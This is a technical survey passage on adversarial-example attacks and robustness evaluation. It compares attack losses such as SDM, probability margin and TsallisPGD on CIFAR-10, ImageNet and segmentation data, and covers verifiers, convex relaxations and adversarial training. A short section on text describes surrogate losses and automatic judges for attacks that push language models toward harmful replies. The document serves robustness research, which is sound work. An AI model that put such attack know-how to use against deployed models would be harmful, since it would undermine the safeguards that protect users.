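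BETA also missed some adversarial examples in tests. On the strongest of nine CIFAR-10 networks, it left a robust accuracy of 70.78%, compared with 70.69% for the four attacks of AutoAttack. The test set has 10,000 images, so AutoAttack found adversarial examples for at least nine images on which BETA found none. Solving the margin problems exactly would have found them all. Over the nine networks, the gap in robust accuracy ranged from 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points.

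These small gaps are still a good result for a simple attack. BETA used 30 steps and no restarts, and was about five times as fast as AutoAttack. But Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, also with 30 steps and no restarts, was slightly stronger on eight of the nine networks and equally strong on the ninth. The comparison therefore supports attacking one class at a time, but does not show that the plain margin is better than other targeted losses.

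Robey and colleagues also propose a smooth version, which replaces the largest difference with

(1/μ) log Σ_{j ≠ y} exp(μ(z_j − z_y))

This is an upper bound on the largest difference, because log-sum-exp is never below the maximum. They describe it as a lower bound, which would preserve the guarantee. With μ = 1, the bound is the smoothed margin s, so an attacker who maximised it would again be maximising the cross-entropy. In the four-class example, μ must be at least about 3.5 for the bound to be highest at the adversarial example.

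### High losses on real networks

In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked the same CIFAR-10 image in two ways, each with a budget of 8/255. Only the attack with the lower loss succeeded.

| | Failed attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of the strongest rival | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Probability of the other eight classes together | 49.5% | 7.8% |
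| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin loss | −0.40 | 0.50 |

The failed attack put almost half of the probability on eight classes that the model was never close to predicting. The successful attack left the true class with a higher probability than the failed attack did, but put most of the rest on one other class. That class's logit was half a unit above the true class's, well below the limit of 2.2 for ten classes.

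To estimate how common such cases are, Liu and colleagues looked for images on which PGD failed but Carlini and Wagner's attack, FAB or Jitter succeeded. On the three networks for which they print results, they found between 173 and 215 such images. PGD's loss on these was on average 0.10 to 0.20 higher than the successful attack's. They estimate that such cases make up 1.5 to 3% of images. This may be slightly too high, because PGD's loss may not have been higher on every image they counted.

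The mismatch can also reverse a comparison between classifiers. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) attacked several CIFAR-10 networks, choosing from the same candidate inputs once to maximise the error and once to maximise the cross-entropy. One network kept a higher accuracy than the reference network but also reached a higher cross-entropy, so ranking the two by worst-case loss would have favoured the less accurate one.

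### Sequential Difference Maximization

Liu and colleagues address this by maximising p_r − p_y, where p_r is the probability of the strongest rival. Like the margin loss, this difference is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. They argue that optimising it directly tends to get stuck in local optima, so their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), works in stages.

In the first stage, the attacker minimises p_y. In each later stage n, the attacker maximises a ratio, which takes this form until the attack succeeds:

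(p_r − p_y) / (p_r − p_(n) + 10⁻¹⁰)

Here p_(n) is the n-th largest probability. The numerator is negative, so the ratio rises when the gap to the true class shrinks or when p_r moves further ahead of p_(n). For the failed attack in the table, the third-largest probability is 9.83%, and the loss in stage 3 is −0.100/0.104, or −0.96. Once an attack succeeds, the denominator changes so that the loss still rises as p_(n) falls.

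In stage 2, the second-largest probability is p_r until the attack succeeds, so the denominator is the constant 10⁻¹⁰. The attack uses only the signs of the slopes, which dividing by a positive constant does not change, so this stage is ordinary ascent on p_r − p_y. Stages 3 to 5 resemble the DLR loss, with probabilities in place of logits. With 500 steps, SDM runs through all five stages four times, taking 25 steps in each.

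The next table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The four networks are all ResNet-34s but come from different forms of adversarial training. Every attack used 500 steps in total.

| Training method | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | Auto-PGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.55% | 56.28% | 57.28% | 58.79% |
| MART | 48.47% | 53.70% | 49.37% | 54.43% |
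| HAT | 46.91% | 50.63% | 47.66% | 52.92% |
| LOAT | 45.10% | 49.28% | 45.96% | 51.04% |

SDM beats PGD by 2 to 6 percentage points. On the last three networks, however, Carlini and Wagner's much older loss provides most of that gain, and SDM beats it by 0.7 to 2.3 points. In an earlier version of the work, *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), SDM beat Auto-PGD by 2.80 points on average when Auto-PGD used cross-entropy, but by only 1.57 when it used DLR.

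Other results in the 2026 paper also suggest that the mismatch is a modest problem. On the first network in the table, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack both succeeded on 54.71% of images. PGD alone succeeded on another 1.84%, and Carlini and Wagner's attack alone on 1.57%. Carlini and Wagner's attack therefore missed slightly more images than PGD, even though its loss has the right sign on every input and PGD's loss, the cross-entropy, does not.

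In Liu and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results, SDM loses its lead to Auto-PGD at budgets of 16/255 and above, although they write that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget. At 20/255, Auto-PGD succeeded on 98.27% of images and SDM on 97.92%. The limit of 2.2 logits may explain this. A larger budget usually allows some rival class's logit to exceed the true class's by more than that, which guarantees that the highest cross-entropy is at an adversarial example.

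SDM was 0.25 points weaker than AutoAttack on average but used only 15 to 20% of the computation. Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack made the combination 0.41 points stronger. SDM has more settings to choose than competing attacks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they found good values by experiment and have no theory for them.

### The probability margin loss

The difference p_r − p_y was not new. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, had already used it as a loss, which they call the probability margin loss. Its gradient is

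∇(p_r − p_y) = p_y ∇(−log p_y) + p_r ∇(log p_r)

The first term raises the cross-entropy to the true label, and the second lowers the cross-entropy to the strongest rival. The ordinary margin loss is the sum of the same two terms with equal weights, since z_r − z_y = log p_r − log p_y. With the probability margin loss, the weights change during the attack. Nearly all the weight is on the first term when the network is confident in the true label, and the weights become equal as the rival's probability approaches the true label's.

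In the four-class example, this loss has a positive slope at δ = 0, so the search moves towards the adversarial example. The loss is also highest at the adversarial example, where it is 0.05, compared with −0.03 at δ = −1.

Carlini and Wagner's f₂ is the targeted version of this difference, cut off at zero, and it failed on more than half of their images. Flatness at the start of the search hurt f₂, but it does much less harm to Xie and colleagues' attack. Their attack uses PGD, which takes only the sign of each slope and so needs no constant c. They also attacked adversarially trained networks, whose predictions are usually less confident.

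Xie and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with each of four losses on 29 of the most robust published networks. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the networks.

| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin loss | Probability margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RWRN-70-16 | 73.98% | 72.03% | 71.94% | 71.76% |
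| CIFAR-100, XCiT-M12 | 38.87% | 36.15% | 35.80% | 35.16% |
| ImageNet, a mixture of two classifiers | 67.55% | 61.05% | 59.79% | 59.20% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.42% | 59.17% | 58.63% | 57.24% |

The probability margin loss was the strongest of the four on every network, but by only 0.03 to 1.56 points over the next best, with the largest gains on ImageNet. Cross-entropy should do worst on ImageNet, because with 1,000 classes it has the widest range of loss values that guarantee neither a correct nor an incorrect classification. But cross-entropy beat the margin loss on 3 of the 11 ImageNet networks, and on 6 with Auto-PGD. A loss can have its maximum in the right place and still be hard to maximize. Xie and colleagues suggest that losses based on probabilities help the search because they take every class into account, whereas the margin loss considers only the highest-scoring wrong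 class at each step.

Their full attack also works in stages, first lowering p_y or raising p_r, alternating between restarts, and then maximising the difference. Combined with targeted Auto-PGD, it was stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, and took a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so it is unclear how much SDM's extra stages add.

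### Images with a label for every pixel

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, sky or pedestrian, to every pixel. The attacker wants to make as many of these labels wrong as possible with one change to the image. The obvious surrogate for this goal is the sum of the cross-entropies of all pixels, but pixels that are already wrong can dominate the sum.

A higher loss can fail to give an adversarial example even with two classes, where the cross-entropy of a single label is highest when the wrong class leads the true one by the most. Suppose an image has two pixels and the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1. The wrong class leads the true one by 3 + 2δ on pixel 1 and by −1 − 1.5δ on pixel 2.

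| δ | Lead on pixel 1 | Lead on pixel 2 | Wrong labels | Summed cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.29 |
| 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3.36 |
| 1 | 5 | −2.5 | 1 | 5.09 |

Pixel 1 is misclassified from the start, but increasing δ still raises its loss faster than it lowers the loss of pixel 2. PGD therefore increases δ and never reaches δ = −1, where both pixels are misclassified. The margin loss has the same problem, because the sum of the two leads, 2 + 0.5δ, is also highest at δ = 1. To prevent this, a pixel's loss has to stop growing, or at least grow more slowly, once the pixel is misclassified.

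*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) explains the problem through the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits, p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is the one-hot label. The paper's upper and lower bounds on the gradient's length both grow as the true class's probability falls. If that probability is 0.99, the length is at most 0.014, and if it is 0.01, the length is at least 0.99. A confidently wrong pixel can therefore affect the image update at least 70 times as much as a confidently right one, before accounting for how strongly the logits respond to changes in the image.

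Researchers have tried several ways of shifting the weight to pixels that are still right:

- *SegPGD* (2022) splits the loss into a part for correctly classified pixels and a part for wrong ones. The attack starts with only the first part and gradually brings in the second.
- Croce and colleagues' masked cross-entropy leaves out every pixel that is already wrong. This makes the loss jump whenever a label changes, and because nothing holds the wrong pixels in place, they can become correct again.
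- Croce and colleagues also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label. Its gradient fades to zero as the true class's probability approaches zero, so it needs no mask.
- Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, use a family of losses with an adjustable parameter q.

The loss of Matyasko and colleagues is

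L_q = (1 − p_y^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y^(1−q). As q approaches 1, the loss becomes the cross-entropy. With q = 0, the loss is 1 − p_y. This is enough to solve the two-pixel example, where the summed loss becomes 1.35 at δ = −1 and 1.07 at δ = 1. Smaller values of q concentrate the attack on pixels that the network classifies correctly with more confidence. No single value was best across networks and budgets, so Matyasko and colleagues raise q from −2 to 1 during the attack.

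The comparison used 300 steps for each loss. The table shows the share of pixels in Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with labelled objects, that one robust network still labels correctly after each attack. Without an attack, the network labels 92.7% of pixels correctly.

| Budget | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | Jensen–Shannon | Masked cross-entropy | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
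| 8/255 | 77.2% | 73.0% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| 12/255 | 53.1% | 35.9% | 38.4% | 31.5% | 30.7% |

At 12/255, the choice of loss makes a difference of 22 percentage points, far more than for most single-label classifiers. At 4/255, it makes almost no difference, probably because few pixels are misclassified at any stage of the attack, which leaves few that can dominate the sum. The masked loss is the weakest of the five losses at the smallest budget and the second strongest at the largest. Croce and colleagues therefore combine three attacks and keep the worst result for the model on each image, the same approach AutoAttack uses for classifiers.

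Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU) rather than pixel accuracy. For each class, one divides the number of pixels correctly given that label by the number that have it in the prediction, the truth or both, and then averages over the classes. Since the counts run over the whole test set, an attacker cannot optimise the score one image at a time. Croce and colleagues replace it with the average accuracy per class, which is never lower than mIoU. The attacker wants to reduce mIoU, so by Robey and colleagues' reasoning an upper bound is the right kind. The attack uses another surrogate, a masked cross-entropy that gives pixels of rare classes more weight. It produced the lowest mIoU of five single attacks in 15 of 18 tests.

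### Text

Success is harder to define for language models. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An attacker usually wants a certain kind of reply, and many different texts would do. One possible surrogate is the cross-entropy of a single fixed reply, which is low when the model is likely to write exactly those words.

The likelihood of a fixed reply is a loose proxy for the attacker's aim. The model may give the attacker what they want in different words while the fixed reply remains very unlikely. It may also become more likely to write the fixed reply but still usually write something harmless. A classifier's label follows from its logits by a fixed rule, but no such rule connects the likelihood of one text to the meaning of the replies a model gives.

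Evaluators therefore judge the replies directly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) compares six automatic judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and responses. It measures how often each judge agrees with the experts, and counts false alarms and missed cases separately. The reported success rate of an attack on a language model depends on the judge as well as on the loss.

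## Why gradient search works on a non-convex loss

Finding adversarial examples for ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can succeed on every network unless P = NP. But this is a worst-case result, and trained networks seem much easier to search. PGD usually needs only a few dozen steps to fool an ordinarily trained network.

### A classifier that hides a logic puzzle

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, base their hardness proof on a standard NP-hard puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. In their network, each input x_j represents a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x_j represents its negation. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

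1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The sum over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when the choice solves the formula.

Inputs between 0 and 1 can make the network accept a formula that has no solution. If every input is 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and the network counts every clause as true. Katz and colleagues add ReLUs to exclude such inputs, but their published condition still allows 0.5. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, fix this error and a second gap in the proof. They confirm that the problem is NP-complete and show that it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because a solver can solve one linear program for each combination of on and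 off ReLUs.

A similar construction gives a two-class image classifier that is hard to attack. For a formula with n clauses, let the wrong class lead the true one by

½ − Σ ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) − (n + 1) Σ_j (½ − |x_j − ½|)

The first sum runs over the clauses and the second over the pixels. Every pixel in the original picture is grey (0.5), and the attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.5. Moving a pixel towards the nearer of 0 and 1 always increases the lead, so every picture whose pixels are all black or white is a local maximum. At these maxima, the lead is ½ minus the number of false clauses, which is positive only if the picture satisfies the formula. PGD climbs to one of these pictures and stops. With 30 pixels, there are about a billion such pictures, and only one of them may be an adversarial example.

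### A near miss is usually good enough

An attacker only needs a point beyond the decision boundary, so a lower peak may work as well as the highest one. In the two-pixel example with a budget of 0.3, PGD sometimes ends at the fox corner, where the cross-entropy is 1.41, instead of the corner where it is 2.20, but the classifier is wrong at both. Lower peaks are useful when the budget is well above the smallest change that causes an error. They don't help with the puzzle classifier, which gives the correct label at every peak that isn't a solution.

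In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much larger a gradient attack's changes are than the smallest changes that would work. On small MNIST networks with 24 units per hidden layer, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on ten images towards each of the nine wrong labels. They then used Reluplex, an exact solver that Katz and colleagues had built, to search for smaller changes until it could prove it had found the minimum to within 0.001. The table covers only the runs that the solver finished.

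| Network and norm | Runs finished | Mean change, attack | Mean smallest change | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The usual L∞ budget for MNIST is 0.3, about eight times the mean smallest change that fools the ordinary network, so an attack that finds a change 12% larger than the smallest still succeeds easily. The gap matters only for images whose smallest change is just inside the budget, which are more common when a network is robust. The solver finished fewer than half of the runs on the ordinary network, and those may have been the easier ones.

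In many cases the smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack had found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. Starting from random points near the image helped little. But after a small step towards the proven best example, gradient descent reached it. The route to that example therefore began close to the original image, but random steps in 784 dimensions rarely led to it.

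### Many peaks of similar height

Mądry and colleagues explored the loss surface by running PGD from random points in the L∞ budget around MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, up to 100,000 times for a single image. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the budget, and the angles between the changes to the image were close to 90 degrees. The final cross-entropy values, however, were close together and had no outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

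The loss was convex along the straight line between two of these peaks. It was highest at the ends and clearly lower in the middle, though still well above the loss at a random point. In the two-pixel example, the loss halfway between the two peaks is 1.37, lower than at either peak. An attacker who averages two adversarial examples can therefore expect the result to be weaker than either.

Mądry and colleagues conjecture that attacks using only gradients will not find much better peaks than PGD does. Their experiment supports this for gradient searches from random starting points, but they acknowledge that it cannot exclude isolated peaks with a much higher loss. If the starting points that lead to such a peak filled 0.003% of the budget's volume, 100,000 random starts would have a 95% chance of finding the peak. But in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, even a box half as wide as the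 budget in every direction fills only about 10⁻²³⁶ of the budget's volume.

Local maxima with similar loss can also lie on different sides of the decision boundary. The next table shows how the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network varies with attack effort at ε = 0.3.

| Attack | Steps per run | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
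| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Some peaks around an image are better for the attacker than others, so 20 runs can succeed where one fails. With 100 steps per run, the extra runs fooled the network on another 2.5% of images.

### How linear is a trained network?

According to Goodfellow and colleagues, gradient attacks work because networks are close to linear over small distances. Designers choose ReLUs partly because near-linear networks are easier to train, and they tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the steep, nearly linear middle of the S-shaped curve. On a two-class linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the limit ε. It is also very effective on deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 network misclassified 87.15% of adversarial images with ε = 0.1, giving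 the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

In the comparison of the seven penalty functions, the target's logit had a correlation above 0.9 with the distance travelled along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is further evidence that the logit changes roughly linearly along that line, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a curve can also have a high correlation. Between 0 and 1, t³ has a correlation of 0.92 with t, although its slope rises from 0 to 3.

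If the logits of a two-class model were exactly linear within the budget, an attacker would gain nothing after the first step. The difference between one-step FGSM and multi-step PGD is therefore a rough measure of how much linearity explains. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, one step reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 56.1% and 20 steps reduced it to 45.8%, so one step achieved three quarters of the total drop. On their MNIST network, it achieved only about a third. They also found adversarial changes that pointed against the gradient at the original image, which a linear approximation cannot explain.

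In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly by counting the activation regions between an image and its FGSM version. Their method follows a straight line through the network one layer at a time. On each linear piece found so far, the input to every ReLU changes at a constant rate, so a division gives the point where that input reaches zero and the piece has to be split. The method often takes only seconds, even on networks with more than 60,000 units.

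The lines crossed many regions. On an ordinarily trained network, a line in the FGSM direction typically crossed about 1.36 times as many as one in a random direction. The gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

The claim that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region, or at least have similar gradients, has been refuted. But a one-step attack can still succeed if the loss keeps rising in the direction of the step. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) at the image and (4, −2) further on. The difference between the two gradients is three times as long as the first, yet the slope along the FGSM direction, (1, 1), is 2 at both points. A large change in the gradient can leave the attack unaffected if most of the change is at right angles to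 the step.

### Random networks

For networks with random weights, near-linearity is a theorem. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ_ℓ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ·x)

with d inputs and k hidden units. The sign of f is the label, and ψ is the activation function, such as a ReLU. Each a_ℓ is 1 or −1 at random, and each w_ℓ is a random vector of length about 1. If ψ is smooth and x has length √d, then with high probability:

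- f(x) is at most about 1 in size
- its gradient has a length of about 1
- its curvature in any direction is at most about 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors

Over a distance R, the gradient therefore changes by at most about R/√d. The attacker needs a step of length about 1 to change the sign of f, and the gradient stays almost constant over this distance, so one gradient step is enough. This step is only 1/√d as long as the input, or about 2% for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

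ReLUs have kinks, so Bubeck and colleagues bound the change in the gradient directly instead of using the curvature. Their proof needs somewhat more hidden units than inputs, but the number of hidden units must not grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In a rough calculation with 3,072 inputs and 200,000 hidden units, a step of length 1 switches about 1,100 ReLUs on or off but changes the gradient by only about 11%. Each switch adds or removes a small vector in a random direction, and these vectors mostly cancel out. A path can therefore cross many activation regions, as in Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiment, while the function stays almost linear along it.

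*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar one-step result for a wider range of activation functions, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) studies deeper networks. These networks are all untrained, however, and training can remove the weakness to one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still classifies 56.1% of images correctly after FGSM, a one-step attack, and Bubeck and colleagues call a theoretical explanation of such cases an open challenge.

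### Step sizes, momentum and Auto-PGD

Haldar and Song (2023) show in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* that a smooth loss would never fall along the attacker's path if the steps were infinitely small. The path can still end at a local maximum, a saddle point, or a point on the edge of the budget where the gradient points straight outwards.

Real attacks take larger steps and can jump over a narrow peak. Suppose the attacker can change one pixel by δ, with a budget of 1, and the wrong class leads by 0.02 − |δ − 0.33|. The attack succeeds if δ is between 0.31 and 0.35. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.25, the search moves to 0.25 and then alternates between 0.5 and 0.25 forever. If the attacker returns to the best point, 0.25, and halves the step, the search alternates between 0.375 and 0.25. Halving the step again takes it from 0.375 to 0.3125, where the classifier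 is wrong.

Using a tiny step size from the start also works poorly, because the search moves slowly and climbs to the nearest local maximum. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levelled off after a few steps for all but extremely small step sizes, and the extremely small ones did not give better results. Their method, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps to explore the allowed perturbations and reduces the step size when progress slows, so the user chooses only the total number of steps.

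1. Start with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the budget.
2. From the current point x, take an ordinary PGD step to a point z. Then move to Π(x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − x_previous)). The last term is the momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous move. If two successive moves point in opposite directions, they partly cancel.
3. Remember the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since then.
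5. After halving the step size, continue from the best point so far.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stretch gives the search time to explore. If the search halves its step size at every checkpoint up to step 93, the step size falls to ε/64.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with the best of six versions of PGD on each of 43 networks. Auto-PGD was stronger on 32 of them with the cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the exceptions were networks with unusable gradients, on which PGD did best with a fixed step size of 2ε. The large steps probably helped on these networks by sampling many points rather than by following the slope.

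A flat loss curve therefore doesn't prove that the search has found the best attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) also warns against judging robustness by loss curves, but one of the comparisons behind this warning is misleading because its losses come from attacks with ε = 0.1 and its accuracies from attacks with ε = 0.2. Durgule trained two small networks to resist PGD on Fashion-MNIST clothing images, one with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. Their mean losses under attack levelled off at similar values, 0.388 and 0.440, while their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Against attacks with ε = 0.1, which produced those losses, the robust accuracies were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%.

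Durgule's measurements of gradient direction are more informative. At the first step of the attack, the cosine of the angle between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for the network trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained with ε = 0.2. The second network was more robust even though its gradient turned much more sharply. But sharp turns also make a network harder to attack with gradients, and Durgule used only 20 steps and three restarts, so 68.24% may be too high.

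### What a failed search leaves open

Anyone can check an adversarial example once it is found, but a failed search does not prove that none exists. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *SoundnessBench* by building 26 networks with 206 adversarial examples that common attacks fail to find.

For each of many inputs, they chose a random change within the budget and trained the network to mislabel the changed input, while also training it to resist PGD everywhere else in the budget. These goals conflict, because correcting the network at one point often undid its training at another, so they kept training on the changes that PGD had found in several recent rounds. They also limited how far the wrong class could lead at the chosen change, because a larger lead made that change easier to find. Finally, they removed every case that a stronger attack could solve.

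Zhou and colleagues planted adversarial examples to test verifiers, programs that try to prove that a budget contains no adversarial example. A false proof can go unnoticed if no attack or other verifier finds a counterexample. In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou appeared to prove every case in one set, but the organisers later traced the results to a problem with an external solver. The planted examples exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, including Marabou. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a similar set of tests, in which every case has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug.

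Planted examples show that a network can have errors that gradient attacks miss, but they don't show how often this happens by accident. Zhou and colleagues had to train for it deliberately and still discarded some of the results.

### What a convex relaxation proves

A verifier can avoid searching a non-convex surface by replacing the network with a convex problem that allows more outputs than the network can really produce. Suppose the input t of a ReLU can vary between l and u within the budget, where l is negative and u is positive. The ReLU's output r then satisfies

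r ≥ 0, r ≥ t, and r ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. If the verifier replaces every such ReLU with its triangle, it can use a linear program to compute an upper bound on the lead a wrong class could have over the true one in the real network. If this bound is negative for every wrong class, the budget contains no adversarial example. If it is positive for some class, the point the linear program found may be impossible for the real network, so an adversarial example may or may not exist.

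Unlike the convexity of the cross-entropy inside an activation region, the relaxation covers the whole budget at once, but its bounds can be loose.

A small example shows how loose they can be. Let a wrong class lead by

2 · ReLU(δ) − ReLU(2δ) − 0.5

where δ is between −ε and ε. The two ReLU terms always cancel, so the true lead is −0.5 everywhere and no adversarial example exists for any budget. In the relaxation, however, the two outputs can vary separately within their triangles. At δ = 0, the first can be as high as ε/2 while the second is zero, which gives a lead of ε − 0.5.

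| ε | True largest lead | Limit from the relaxation | Proof of robustness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | Yes |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Yes |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | No |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | No |

Changes of every size are safe, but the relaxation can only guarantee this for changes smaller than 0.5. In a deep network, loose limits in one layer also widen the ranges l to u in the next, so the error can grow from layer to layer.

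*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always certify a safe distance within a factor of about ln n of the true smallest adversarial change. Here n is the number of neurons, and changes are measured in the L1 norm. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. This is a worst-case result, and the gap between the certified distance and the true smallest change may be much smaller on a particular trained network.

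A verifier can close the gap by splitting the problem. In the example, it can treat negative and positive δ separately. Each ReLU then stays off or on throughout each half, so the relaxation is exact, and each half gives a lead of −0.5. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how Reluplex makes such splits, creating one new problem for each of a ReLU's two states. With 300 ReLUs, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, but Reluplex can leave many ReLUs unsplit.

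Even so, exact answers can take a long time to compute. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) notes that Reluplex can need several hours to find the smallest change for one input to a network with 300 neurons, and recommends certified lower limits on that change as the practical alternative. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks of this size from a prototype system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. For one input, it took six seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 altered the network's advice, but four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. For another input, it found an adversarial example within 0.05 in 24 seconds, but needed ten minutes to prove there was none within 0.025.

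## Convex losses in adversarial training

Verifiers judge a network after training. Adversarial training tries to make the network robust in the first place. At every step, the defender attacks a batch of training images and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as minimising the robust loss, which is the average over the training examples of

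max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The attacker maximises the loss over the input and the defender minimises it over the weights, so convexity has to be checked separately for each problem. If the loss were convex in the weights, the defender could not get stuck in a poor local minimum.

### Linear classifiers

With two classes, let the label y be 1 or −1 and let the classifier predict the sign of the score w·x + b. The cross-entropy is then the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). Ignoring the pixel range, an attacker with an L∞ budget can lower y(w·x + b) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

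log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

For the four-pixel picture in the section on targeted attacks, where ε = 0.1 and ‖w‖₁ = 6.5, the attack raises the loss from 0.44 to 0.72.

This worst-case loss is convex in w and b. For any fixed change δ, the loss L_δ is convex in the weights, so for two settings of the weights u and v,

L_δ(λu + (1 − λ)v) ≤ λL_δ(u) + (1 − λ)L_δ(v) ≤ λ max L(u) + (1 − λ) max L(v)

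where max L is the worst-case loss. The inequality holds for every δ, including the worst one at the point between u and v, so the worst-case loss is convex too. The proof does not use the shape of the budget or the curvature in δ. It works just as well for an L0 budget, which is not a convex set.

For a linear classifier, the attacker can solve the inner problem with a formula and the defender can solve the outer one by gradient descent. Convexity also makes the trained classifier easier to analyse. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues derive an exact description of it for convex losses when the input dimension and the number of examples grow in a fixed ratio.

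The defender still has to take gradual steps. Suppose the input is a single number, x = 0.1y, and the attacker can change it by 0.3. If the weight w is positive, the attacker moves x to −0.2y, for which the best weight is negative. The attacker then moves x to 0.4y, for which the best weight is positive again. If both sides always switch to their best answer, the weight keeps changing sign, although the robust loss has its minimum at w = 0. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that such alternating training may fail to converge for a linear classifier, even though the game has a unique equilibrium with a robust classifier.

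### Networks with hidden layers

The proof fails at its first step for a deep network because the loss is not convex in the weights even for a fixed δ. For the two-layer network with logit w₁w₂x from the section on convexity in the weights, with x = 1 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.341 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but 0.693 halfway between them.

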